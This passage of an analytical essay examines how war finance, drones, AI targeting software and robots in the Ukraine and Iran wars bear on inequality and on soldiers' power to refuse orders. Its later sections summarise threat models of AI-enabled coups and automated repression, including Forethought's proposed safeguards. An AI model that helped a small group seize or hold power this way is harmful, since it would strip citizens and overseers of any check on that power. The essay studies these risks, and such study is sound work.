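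If his theory is right, wars fought with expensive weapons should move some of the cost of defence onto the rich, provided the government pays for them through progressive taxes while they are being fought. That would not make the poor richer, but it would be one way war could still favour them without conscription.

### From war taxes to borrowing

The United States paid for the entire Korean War through taxes, according to Kreps and Rao (2021), in *The Modern State*. In August 1950, 70% of Americans told Gallup they would pay more tax to finance the military. Support fell as the war turned into a stalemate with no clear goal, and Congress resisted further increases. During the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson delayed a tax rise because he feared that a debate about the cost would lead Congress to cut his social programmes. In 1968 he introduced a 10% surcharge on income tax, which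 Kreps and Rao count as the last American war tax.

In *Taxing Wars* (2018), the political scientist Sarah Kreps explains why the United States stopped raising special taxes for its wars. As Tankel summarises her argument in *Book Review Roundtable*, Americans no longer fight wars that seem to threaten their survival, and they already pay high peacetime taxes for pensions and other services, so politicians avoid asking for more. Borrowing lets a government fight now and decide later who pays. Other democracies have also stopped raising special taxes for wars, so American politics alone cannot explain the change.

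Bilmes (2025), in *The Ghost Budget*, calls the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan the first American wars since the Revolution that the government financed almost entirely with debt. President George W. Bush cut taxes in 2001 and again in 2003, the year of the invasion of Iraq. Federal taxes fell from 18.8% of GDP in 2001 to 16.2% at the start of 2020, while federal debt held by the public rose from $3.5 trillion to over $20 trillion. Just Security's *The Ghost Budget* attributes at least $2.2 trillion of that increase, about an eighth, to war spending.

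Bilmes also lists tax increases for the Gulf War of 1991, which seems to contradict Kreps and Rao. But Congress raised the top income tax rate in 1990 as part of a deal to reduce the deficit, and allied governments paid most of the war's cost.

Borrowing also reduced debate, because Congress has to hold hearings before it raises taxes. Bilmes found that the two tax-writing committees discussed war finance in 10 of the 16 hearings where it might have come up during the Korean War, 21 of 29 during the Vietnam War, and 8 of 67 between 2001 and 2018. Most of the money for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went through emergency budgets, which were exempt from normal spending limits.

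In 2009 three Democratic members of Congress proposed an income surtax to pay for sending more troops to Afghanistan. They complained that "the only people who've paid any price" for the wars were military families, and said everyone should share the burden. Their argument resembled the compensatory argument of 1917, but leaders of both parties opposed the tax and it failed. Very few families had anyone in the war, so few voters could make the argument on their own behalf.

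The effect of war debt on inequality is unclear. Interest of 3% on $2.2 trillion of war debt is $66 billion a year, which taxpayers pay to whoever owns the bonds. Rich families own more bonds than poor ones, but they also pay more tax, and foreigners and the central bank own much of the debt. American prices rose slowly for most of the two decades after 2001, so the bonds kept most of their value, unlike French bonds after the First World War.

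### How Europe is paying to rearm

European countries began to rearm on a large scale after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In June 2025, NATO members set a target of spending 5% of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035, although Spain said it would not need to spend that much. Governments have so far paid for rearmament mainly by borrowing.

In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution so that defence spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards its limit on government debt. Its 2026 budget included about €108 billion for defence. Sweden's parties agreed in June 2025 to borrow up to 300 billion kronor for defence. The European Union relaxed its budget rules to let members spend up to an extra 1.5% of GDP a year on defence for four years, and set up a €150 billion fund to lend them money for weapons. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion jointly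 and lend it to Ukraine in 2026 and 2027.

Some governments found money in other ways, and most of these did not target the rich.

- Britain cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to help raise defence spending.
- Denmark abolished a public holiday from 2024, so employees work an extra day.
- Estonia raised value-added tax, which falls heavily on poorer households, from 22% to 24% in July 2025. It dropped a planned defence tax on company profits.
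- The parties forming a new Dutch government proposed a "freedom contribution" in January 2026, to be paid by households and businesses generally.

Lithuania has come closest to taxing the rich for defence. In 2023 it introduced a temporary 60% tax on banks' windfall income from higher interest rates, and used the money for military roads and other infrastructure. From 2026 it raised the tax rate from 20% to 25% on part of the income of people who earn more than three times the average wage, in a package its government presented partly as a way to fund defence. Poland raised its tax on bank profits from 19% to 30% for 2026, also citing the cost of defence. These taxes are far smaller than those of the world wars, and customers as well as shareholders may bear the taxes on banks.

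Elsewhere, the rich have not faced new taxes for rearmament, or have gained from other changes. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron promised that France would increase defence spending without raising taxes. In October the National Assembly rejected a 2% minimum tax on the largest fortunes, which had been proposed mainly for fairness and to reduce the budget deficit. Germany has passed a law lowering its corporate tax rate from 15% to 10% between 2028 and 2032, while borrowing heavily for defence. The share price of Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, rose more than tenfold between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2025. Campaigners denounced war profits in 1917, but so far the recent gains have not led to a broad movement to conscript wealth.

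This may change if conscription returns on a large scale. Latvia brought it back in 2024 and Croatia in 2026, but each calls up only a few thousand people a year.

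## What AI replaces in war and what it does not

Two wars in 2026 provide the best evidence so far on premise 3, the claim that AI removes a ruler's need for large numbers of people. Russia and Ukraine are in the fifth year of a war that both sides fight largely with drones. On 28 February the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran, and American forces used AI to help choose targets.

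Armies do many kinds of work besides shooting, and machines have taken over some of it much faster than the rest.

### Fighting

Drones now cause most casualties in the war in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, counted 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and late October (*Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). Ukraine has reasons to publish high figures, but Michael Kofman, an American analyst of the war, also attributes most daily casualties to drones (quoted in Noahpinion, *The future of war is the future of society*).

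Most of these drones still have a human pilot, who has to sit close enough to the front to come under attack. Kofman reports that casualties in many Ukrainian brigades have shifted from the infantry, few of whom are still at the front, to drone crews and supply troops. Software is beginning to do part of the pilot's job. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can recognise 64 types of military equipment and continue an attack after losing its radio link. In one demonstration, a single operator controlled more than 200 drones.

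Drone units can do a lot of damage with few people. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch that specialises in drones, have 2.5% of the military's personnel and hit 35% of the targets, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. If other drone units worked at the same rate, about 7% of the personnel, or 61,000 people in an army of 900,000, could carry out 95% of the strikes. This estimate is rough because the specialists probably have the best pilots and equipment, and because a count of targets is not quite a count of strikes. It also leaves out everyone who supplies the crews, repairs their drones or stops Russian soldiers from advancing past them.

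### Targeting

In the 2003 Iraq war, the Americans had a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff that was known for its efficiency. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using software called the Maven Smart System matched its performance, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Maven, whose main supplier is Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and other data on a single map. Computer vision marks possible targets, and a person checks them. The software then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit each target by distance, fuel and time. The person orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting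 data and 3% analysing it.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven software. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven users also increased, from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A targeting cell needs far fewer people than before, but the Pentagon has given the software to many more units, so it is unclear whether total staffing has fallen.

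Much of the remaining human work is checking what the software suggests, often very quickly. In Gaza, Israeli analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation from a system called Lavender, which flagged some 37,000 people. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports more than 170 deaths. Press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. More careful checking would require more analysts, but thousands rather than millions.

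### Supply and evacuation

The last few kilometres before a front-line position are among the most dangerous in Ukraine, because drones watch every road. Some soldiers have had to walk up to 25 km to reach or leave their positions (Bidochko 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). Small wheeled or tracked robots now make many of these trips.

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, or about a thousand a day (Ukrinform, *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць*, 2026). Units earn points for missions that officials verify, so some of the increase may come from better reporting.

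Robots in the 3rd Assault Brigade were delivering 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month by January 2026. Soldiers carrying 25 kg at a time would need to make 400 trips a day to move 300 tons a month. About 19 in 20 of the brigade's robot missions are for supply or evacuation, and 2% are for combat. Bidochko concludes that the robots mainly save labour rather than make the army more lethal. Commanders can also accept losses of robots that they would not accept among soldiers. One Ukrainian was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and the enemy destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him back.

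Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, since a separate tally by Ukraine's General Staff gives only 3,213 for the whole war. But an army that relies on robots still needs people in reserve to take over when the enemy destroys its robots.

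### Repair and production

Machines do little of the repair work. Workshops have appeared along the whole 1,200 km front. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes one where a mechanic and his colleagues prepare four-wheeled robots that carry 20 kg of explosives. Mines, drones and rough ground often destroy ground robots, so the army constantly needs new ones.

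Weapons production probably needs fewer workers than it did in the world wars. Ukraine built around 4 million drones and robots in 2025, according to Andreas Urbanski's RUSI commentary *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*. If each one takes ten hours to assemble, that year's output would need 40 million hours of work, or about 20,000 full-time workers. American war factories employed millions during the Second World War.

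The calculation omits the people who make the parts, many of them in China, and the factories that still make shells, missiles and armoured vehicles. Russian officials put employment in the country's arms industry at about 3.8 million in 2024, more than twice the authorised strength of its armed forces. A long war can therefore still need millions of workers even when drones do most of the killing.

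### Holding ground

Robots can do more of the work of holding a line, but they still cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front that machines increasingly hold. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, says infantry now do only 10% of what they did before drones became widespread. He wants robots to replace about a third of the corps' front-line troops by the end of 2026.

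Attacks by robots alone are still rare. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it fired on targets. Russian sources reported a much larger attack near Lyman by 28 armed robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Russian drones defeated it. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat matters little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and a later attack might get through.

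### How many people still serve

| | People in the armed forces | Population | Mobilisation rate | Number needed to reach 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 900,000 (early 2025) | about 30 million in government-held areas | 3.0% | 600,000 |
| Russia | 1.5 million (authorised since late 2024) | 146 million | 1.0% | 2.9 million |
| United States | 1.28 million (active duty, 2024) | 340 million | 0.4% | 6.8 million |

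Only Ukraine exceeds the 2% threshold. Its present population is uncertain, but even with the 41 million people it had before the invasion, the rate would be 2.2%. Its army would have to shrink by a third to fall below the threshold at today's population.

Russia's figure is an upper limit because authorised strength includes unfilled posts, though it omits the National Guard. The share of Russians who have served at some point is higher. Russia had about 900,000 troops before the invasion, called up 300,000 reservists in 2022, and reported 400,000 to 500,000 new recruits a year from 2023 to 2025. These add up to roughly 2.5 million people, or 1.7% of the population. Including reservists would raise the American rate to only about 0.6%.

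### The case that machines end mass mobilisation

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that infantry will become obsolete because people are too expensive. Soldiers cost more as wages rise and societies value each life more, while machines get cheaper, so he expects war to become more capital-intensive. American budgets are already moving in that direction. Based on figures in *Ghost in the Machine*, the Pentagon's base budget was about $320,000 per active-duty member in 2008, and its 2024 request was about $700,000, an increase of about half after inflation.

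Governments also have fewer young people to call on. China's population will shrink by 250 million by 2050, according to Urbanski, who thinks fighting machines are becoming a demographic necessity for China, Russia and Germany. The Wire China's *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy* (2026) describes Chinese plans for "intelligentized warfare" with swarms of drones and uncrewed vessels. But Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission that the centralised command of the Chinese armed forces could delay fully autonomous warfare.

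In *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay, US Army major Bradley Craycraft argues that kings who needed peasants to carry muskets had to give them rights in exchange, while a state with autonomous weapons can fight without asking its people for anything. His history is too simple. The average share of people who served hardly changed between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, so muskets alone did not create the mass army. His point about the present is stronger, because the United States has fought Iran for nine months without a draft. But he acknowledges that the volunteer army, which predates AI, had already begun to separate American voters from their wars.

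### The case that war still needs large numbers of people

Ukraine has gone further than any other country in using drones and robots, and it still has to conscript soldiers. In 2024 it lowered the age at which men can be mobilised from 27 to 25. In January 2026 Fedorov told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and 2 million people were wanted for avoiding mobilisation. Drones have both reduced and added to the army's work. They force units to scatter and dig in, which makes them harder to supply, and they increase the need for batteries, electronic equipment and trained operators.

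Machines may be reducing Ukraine's losses. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that casualties had fallen by 25% in six months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine's Top General Says*. He credited changes among officers, in mobilisation and in how assault regiments operate, so the fall is not clear evidence that machines are saving lives. Fewer casualties would let Ukraine keep an army of the same size with fewer new conscripts.

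*Ghost in the Machine* gives a more general reason to expect mass armies to return. When two sides have similar technology and one is fighting for survival, each answers the other's escalation until only large numbers of people can settle the war. The essay also cites a British intelligence analyst's failed 2017 prediction that the US military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025, and General Matthew Ridgway's warning in the 1950s that relying on air and naval power could leave a situation on the ground that only foot soldiers could control.

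The Iran war partly supports Ridgway. By July the American commander reportedly told the White House that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. But Washington has not raised a mass army to break the stalemate. A government that isn't fighting for survival can accept an inconclusive war or stop fighting. Countries therefore need large numbers of people most when an equally well-armed enemy has invaded them, and such wars are rare.

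Several European governments are preparing for that possibility by bringing back conscription. Lithuania did so in 2015 and Sweden soon after, both before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Latvia and Croatia have since followed. Denmark began to include women in its draft lottery in 2025 and is lengthening service from four months to eleven. Germany still relies on volunteers, but from 2026 it requires young men to answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve. RUSI reports that Germany can barely find enough volunteers for its target of 260,000 soldiers, and that its new law prepares for a possible return to conscription.

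Even if Germany reached its target, only 0.3% of its people would be in uniform. The new conscription is mostly meant to train reserves, which can quickly become a mass army. Finland, which never ended conscription, plans for a wartime force of 280,000, or 5% of its population. European governments evidently do not believe that machines have made large armies unnecessary. But reservists living at home in peacetime are not yet making a sacrifice that could justify heavy taxes on the rich.

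### Do cheap drones spread power?

Orwell expected cheap weapons to favour ordinary people, and small drones are cheap. In the Iran war, drones costing a few thousand dollars each used up interceptors costing millions, according to Urbanski, and the United States fired about half its Patriot missiles. Other estimates put Iran's Shahed drones at $20,000 to $50,000 each, but even at the higher price, a $4 million interceptor costs 80 times as much as the drone it destroys. A weaker country can therefore impose heavy costs on a stronger one. Craycraft adds that cheap precision weapons help middle powers and armed groups.

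Vision of Humanity reports that drone strikes worldwide rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025. This doesn't show that power has spread far, since the total includes strikes by Russia and Ukraine, which both have large arms industries. A long war also takes a very large number of drones. Russia fired more than 50,000 Shahed drones at Ukraine in 2025. A rebel group may be able to buy a few hundred drones, but it can't replace tens of thousands a year.

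China controls much of the supply of drone parts. It makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors, according to RUSI. It also installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States. Another RUSI paper (2025) describes the West's heavy reliance on Chinese motors, sensors and flight controllers, although production elsewhere is slowly growing. Wealth alone is not enough to close the gap quickly. The Pentagon ordered 22,320 systems under its drone initiative and had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026.

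China has weaknesses too. Cheung noted in 2025 that Chinese robot makers depended on foreign high-end motors and AI processors, and Urbanski adds that China's armed forces have not fought a war since 1979.

The AI models may spread more easily than the factories. Leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and adapt them, and no supplier can switch them off remotely. Maven, by contrast, uses company-owned models. In 2026 Anthropic, which supplied Maven's language model, refused to let the Pentagon remove limits on the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and required contractors to remove its model from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX meanwhile agreed to supply AI to classified networks.

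A company that owns an AI model can withhold its service, as soldiers can, but a government can switch to a rival company more easily than it can replace a mutinous army. The company also has no particular reason to demand higher wages or taxes on the rich in return for its service.

Cheap drones have given weaker states and some armed groups a better chance of resisting stronger ones, but they do much less to strengthen citizens against their own government. Orwell thought a rifle gave power to the person who held it, but a drone operator in a national army depends on a factory, a supply chain and often a satellite connection that others control. Zoë Marriage's *AI warfare and power* similarly argues that AI leaves the hierarchies between rich and poor countries in place.

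### Russian pay and regional incomes

Russia and Ukraine still need large numbers of people, so if premise 2 is right, the war should be making both countries more equal. In Russia, the clearest change is in soldiers' pay. By 2025, a contract soldier at the front earned at least 210,000 roubles a month, more than twice the average wage, and some regions offered signing bonuses of more than 2 million roubles. Families of the dead could receive more than 10 million roubles. Recruits come disproportionately from poor regions, and Laura Solanko, an economist at the Bank of Finland, found that bank deposits grew unusually fast in some of them.

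High pay for a small number of soldiers does not necessarily lower the Gini coefficient. In the earlier example, nine households have $10,000 a year and one has $90,000. Suppose some of the nine send a soldier, and the state raises each of those households to $30,000 with money from outside the group, such as oil revenue.

| Households with a soldier | Gini |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| One | 0.43 |
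| Two | 0.44 |
| Four | 0.40 |
| Six | 0.32 |
| All nine | 0.15 |

The first soldiers' families move ahead of their neighbours, opening a new gap at the bottom. Inequality falls only once more than four of the nine households have someone in the army. A real country would have a different turning point, but perhaps only 2–4% of Russian households have had a soldier in the war. Army pay to so few households can narrow the gap between a poor region and Moscow while widening gaps within the region.

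Other workers gained too. The army and the arms factories took men out of the labour market and hundreds of thousands of people left Russia, so employers competed for those who remained. Average real wages rose by 8–9% a year in 2023 and 2024, and the official poverty rate fell from 11% in 2021 to about 7% in 2024. This wage growth resembles that of the United States in the 1940s, except that pay at the top rose too. Russia's official income Gini was about 0.41 in 2021, 0.40 in 2022 and 0.41 in 2024.

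The Russian state has taken much less from the rich than governments did in the world wars. The top income tax rate is now 22%, and the tax on company profits rose from 20% to 25% in 2025. In 2026 the government also raised value-added tax, which falls heavily on the poor, from 20% to 22%, mainly to pay for defence and security. Forbes counted a record 146 Russian billionaires in 2025.

Inflation in Russia has not ruined savers as it did in France after 1914. Prices rose by 9.5% in 2024, but the central bank's interest rate reached 21%, so people with large deposits could grow richer in real terms. Prosecutors seized companies worth about $50 billion over three years, and the state sold some of them to new private owners. Such seizures change who is rich but do little to make the country more equal.

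### Ukraine's losses

In Ukraine the war has destroyed far more wealth and shrunk some of the largest fortunes. Rinat Akhmetov, the richest Ukrainian, lost two steelworks in Mariupol, and Forbes's estimate of his wealth fell from about $14 billion before the invasion to less than $5 billion. In November 2022 the government took over stakes in five strategic companies, including an oil producer and an engine maker. These losses came from destruction and state control, two of the ways the world wars reduced wealth, and neither required soldiers to bargain.

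Ordinary Ukrainians also lost a great deal. The economy shrank by 29% in 2022, and the World Bank estimated that poverty rose from 5.5% to 24% that year. Most Ukrainian families owned their homes, so bombing destroyed ordinary families' wealth. Someone whose only asset was a flat in Mariupol may have lost everything, while a businessman with money in London or Cyprus kept part of his fortune.

Soldiers' bargaining power shows mainly in their pay. Ukraine added up to 100,000 hryvnias a month for service at the front, several times the average wage, and in 2025 it offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 a million hryvnias for a year's contract. It taxed bank profits at 50% for 2023 and 2024, but the main tax rise on personal incomes was flat. People avoiding mobilisation withhold something the state badly needs, but they do it individually and in hiding, so they can't negotiate over taxes. The state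 has also improved its enforcement. After military police joined the teams that deliver call-up notices, complaints about mobilisation fell by 29%, according to UNITED24 Media.

Nobody can yet say whether Ukraine has become more or less equal. Its Gini coefficient was about 0.26 before the invasion, one of the lowest in the world. Since then, millions of people have left and others live under occupation, so any new survey covers a different population. Russian figures are flawed too, because household surveys miss most of the very rich, the government has stopped publishing many statistics, and the incomes of soldiers' families include compensation for deaths.

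The gains in pay may also disappear quickly. American wage gaps stayed narrow after 1945 partly because the law protected unions. Russia has no strong independent unions, and Ukraine banned strikes under martial law and weakened collective agreements in 2022. Bonuses for soldiers will stop when recruiting stops, and workers will lose some bargaining power when the soldiers come home.

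## Automated force at home

Governments use soldiers and police against their own people as well as against other states, and machines may replace them at home first. Ukraine still conscripts soldiers despite having drones, because Russia also has drones and factories that build more. A crowd in a capital city usually has neither drones nor factories, so the part of premise 3 about fear could come true even if the part about need does not.

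Until now, any ruler who wanted to shoot at a crowd has needed people willing to do it. Soldiers and police may have relatives among the protesters, or grievances of their own, and if enough of them refuse, the ruler can fall within days. Much of an unarmed crowd's power has come from the possibility that they will refuse.

### When troops refused

In Petrograd in March 1917 (February in the calendar Russia then used), soldiers at first obeyed orders to fire on striking workers. According to History.com's *This Day In History*, the workers fled and then came back, and about 1,500 people died. Many soldiers then began letting demonstrators through their lines. On 12 March whole regiments changed sides, and within a day the entire garrison of some 150,000 men had joined the revolt. The tsar abdicated three days later.

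*The Age of World War*, a university history text, contrasts this with 1905, when the army crushed a revolt without mercy. But the army nearly failed the tsar that year too. In *Mutiny amid Repression*, the historian John Bushnell counts 15 mutinies in late October, 86 in the second half of November, and only 16 in the second half of December. The commander of one mutinous Cossack regiment reported that his men had "no desire to protect the interests of landowners and the rich in general". When the government sent four battalions of unreliable sailors to put down rebels in Estonia, it assigned one officer or petty officer to every four men.

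The mutineers won much higher pay, more meat and free bedding, but Bushnell thinks these concessions did little to end the mutinies. In his account, events outside the barracks that December convinced the soldiers that the old authorities were still in charge, and units that had just mutinied went out to shoot civilians.

In Bangladesh in 2024, student protests against a court ruling that reserved government jobs for certain groups grew into a movement to remove the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. The EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, reports that her government imposed curfews with orders to shoot violators on sight, and arrested more than 10,000 people. At least 91 people died in clashes on 4 August. That night the army chief and his generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a new curfew, according to Reuters' *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's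 fate* (2024). Hasina fled to India the next day. The army's leaders may not have acted only out of conscience, since The Week's *Revealed* (2026) reports that they had also concluded that her government could not last.

Madagascar's army went further in 2025. After two weeks of protests over power and water cuts, an elite unit called CAPSAT told other forces to "refuse orders to shoot" and joined the crowd (Connor, *Madagascar*, 2025). Two days later, the president had reportedly fled (DW, *Madagascar*, 2025). The next day, the unit's colonel announced that CAPSAT had taken power and suspended the constitution (International IDEA, *Madagascar*, 2025). The same unit had mutinied in 2009, in the uprising that first brought that president to office.

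The protesters cheered, but ADF's *Madagascar Faces Uncertain Future Under Military Rule* (2026) quotes two researchers who warn that officers often stage such coups to contain a revolution's demands. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, draws a similar lesson from Egypt in openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation*. The Egyptian army let President Mubarak fall in 2011 and took power itself two years later. Removing a ruler this way does not redistribute income. If soldiers' refusal to shoot has made societies more equal, it has probably done so mainly through concessions that rulers made beforehand to avoid testing whether their troops would obey.

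### How often refusal decides a revolt

Cases in which refusal brought down a ruler are weak evidence of how often it does so. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, found that peaceful campaigns are substantially more likely to succeed if security forces defect, and that brutal repression can end them quickly. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that peaceful campaigns make soldiers more likely to defect by shirking, criticising the regime or withdrawing their support, as in Bangladesh, while violent campaigns make them more likely to desert or change sides.

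Defection and success are linked partly because troops abandon governments they expect to lose, which Peace Science Digest describes as "bandwagoning". Some campaigns that soldiers joined would therefore have won without them.

The best-known statistics on peaceful resistance are also disputed. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) found that peaceful campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded more than twice as often as violent ones, partly because they won over members of the armed forces. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) found misreported results and concluded that the data show no clear advantage. Chenoweth and Stephan had corrected their tables that April, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an August reply whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". Because this dispute is about whether peaceful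 methods work better than violent ones, it doesn't settle how much defection matters.

Even without robots, governments have become much better at surviving protest. Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed.

### The forecast that machines will remove the check

Several writers predict that rulers will soon be able to do without soldiers who might refuse orders. Noah Smith and Erik Gartzke make this prediction most directly, but neither cites a case of machines putting down a revolt.

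Smith's history of the gun was the first half of an argument about inequality. In the version of the 2014 essay that Quartz ran as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, he predicts that robot armies will one day cost less than infantry at any scale. He fears that their rich owners, a top 1% he calls the "Robot Lords", could then ignore the other 99%. Even Stalin and Mao, he writes, had to win people over to hold power, but a tyranny enforced by robots would survive any change in public opinion. Automation might also put most people out of work. The obvious remedy would be to tax the rich and give the money to everyone else, but Smith expects the Robot Lords to refuse.

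His evidence is mostly an analogy with Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, whose governments live largely off natural resources and spend heavily on preventing revolt. The comparison is useful, but Saudi Arabia also spends a lot on its citizens. Most armies that now use drones belong to states, so a billionaire would first have to control a government or build an army without a government stopping him.

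In his lecture *Democracy and Robots*, Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, supposes that a government takes what it can from its people, shares it with the supporters it needs and represses the rest, unless repression would cost more than it brings in. Military machines lower that cost, and automation makes people less valuable as workers and soldiers. Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work, which a government can't extract by force and has to reward. He also expects cheaper repression to revive colonial conquest, since a country that can police its own people cheaply can do the same in a weaker neighbour.

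*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that rulers have long recruited enforcers from a different ethnic group than the people they police, hoping that resentment would make them willing to be brutal. Autonomous weapons could fill the same role on a large scale, and surveillance could make dissenters easy to find. The author expects governments to be able to ignore mass protests, though hackers and saboteurs might still disrupt large systems. One commenter replied that pikes, longbows and guns had seriously challenged mounted knights by about 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed. Most European men did not get the vote for another three or four centuries, so weapons can have been only part of the cause of democracy.

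*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. AI could do all of those jobs on one leader's orders if it became far more advanced than it was in 2025, and Forethought thinks this could threaten established democracies too. A ruler who took power this way would have little reason to share income with supporters, let alone with the public. Forethought believes early precautions could make the danger very small, including rules that AI systems must follow the law, audits for hidden loyalties, and limits on how many military systems one person can command.

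### Where the concessions stop

In the earlier example of a threatened revolt, the rich hold 60% of national income and a revolt would destroy 40%. This example shows how much a small change in the odds could matter.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the troops refuse to fire, in which case the revolt is certain to succeed, and a 20% chance that it succeeds if they obey. Its overall chance of success is 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.76. If it succeeds, the poor get the 60% of national income that survives, so they can expect 0.76 × 60% = 45.6% from revolting, and the rich have to give them 5.6% to prevent a revolt.

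If machines take over some of the work and the chance of a decisive refusal falls from 70% to 58%, the revolt's overall chance drops to just under two-thirds. The poor can then expect slightly less from revolting than the 40% they already have, and the concessions stop. A reduction of 12 percentage points is enough, even though refusal is still possible. Gartzke's reasoning implies that the machines' price matters too. Extra loyal guards with the same effect would not be worth hiring at 7% of national income to save 5.6%, but machines that cost 2% would be worth buying.

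The rich could then take more than 60%. If *p* is the chance that a revolt succeeds and μ is the share of income it destroys, the rich can hold a share of at most 1 − *p*(1 − μ) without conceding anything.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Largest share the rich can hold without conceding | Concession if they hold 60% | If they hold 80% | If they hold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 54% | 6% | 26% | 36% |
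| 67% | 60% | 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 70% | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 33% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 94% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a revolt had a 10% chance of success, the rich could take 94% of all income without provoking one. If the record of protest movements since 2010 is a rough guide, many rulers already face odds like that. Yet the richest tenth receive nowhere near 94% of income in any country. Something other than fear of revolt must be limiting their share, and the most obvious explanation is that employers have to pay people whose work they need.

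### Does rule need consent?

Commenters on the Rifleman essay debated whether robots could hold down a hostile country. One argued that the hard part of an occupation is persuading people to accept the government as legitimate, and that robots are no better at this than riflemen. Without that acceptance, a government can draw little from a modern economy, because insurgents can cut it off from its resources. Mass protest can force a government into what amounts to an occupation of its own territory. The commenter estimated, without giving a source, that governments lose such struggles 5–20% of the time.

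Another commenter replied that a government whose robots guard the mines and build more robots no longer needs the population's cooperation. The first answered that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or expel the people who lived there. A third thought the disagreement might depend on whether the government was willing to do that.

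A government with autonomous weapons would need far fewer people to agree to a massacre. In 1905 the tsar's government demanded ruthlessness from its commanders but had trouble finding enough men willing to carry it out.

Consent also matters because people can stop working. All of Petrograd's workers were on strike when the garrison began to waver. The ability to strike protects people only while the economy needs workers. Gartzke's exception for knowledge work has the same weakness, because AI can do a growing part of that work.

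### Who could still refuse

The people who make, operate and repair the machines can still refuse to cooperate. Most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot, and Anthropic refused to lift its limits on what the Pentagon could do with its model. But a ruler would need the cooperation of fewer people than before. In the Ukrainian demonstration mentioned earlier, one operator controlled more than 200 drones. At that ratio, 750 operators could control as many drones as the Petrograd garrison had men. Mechanics and guards would add to the number, and controlling drones in a demonstration is easier than using them against a real uprising. But a ruler could choose a few thousand people carefully and pay them very well. Each refusal would matter more, though, since one operator could ground 200 drones.

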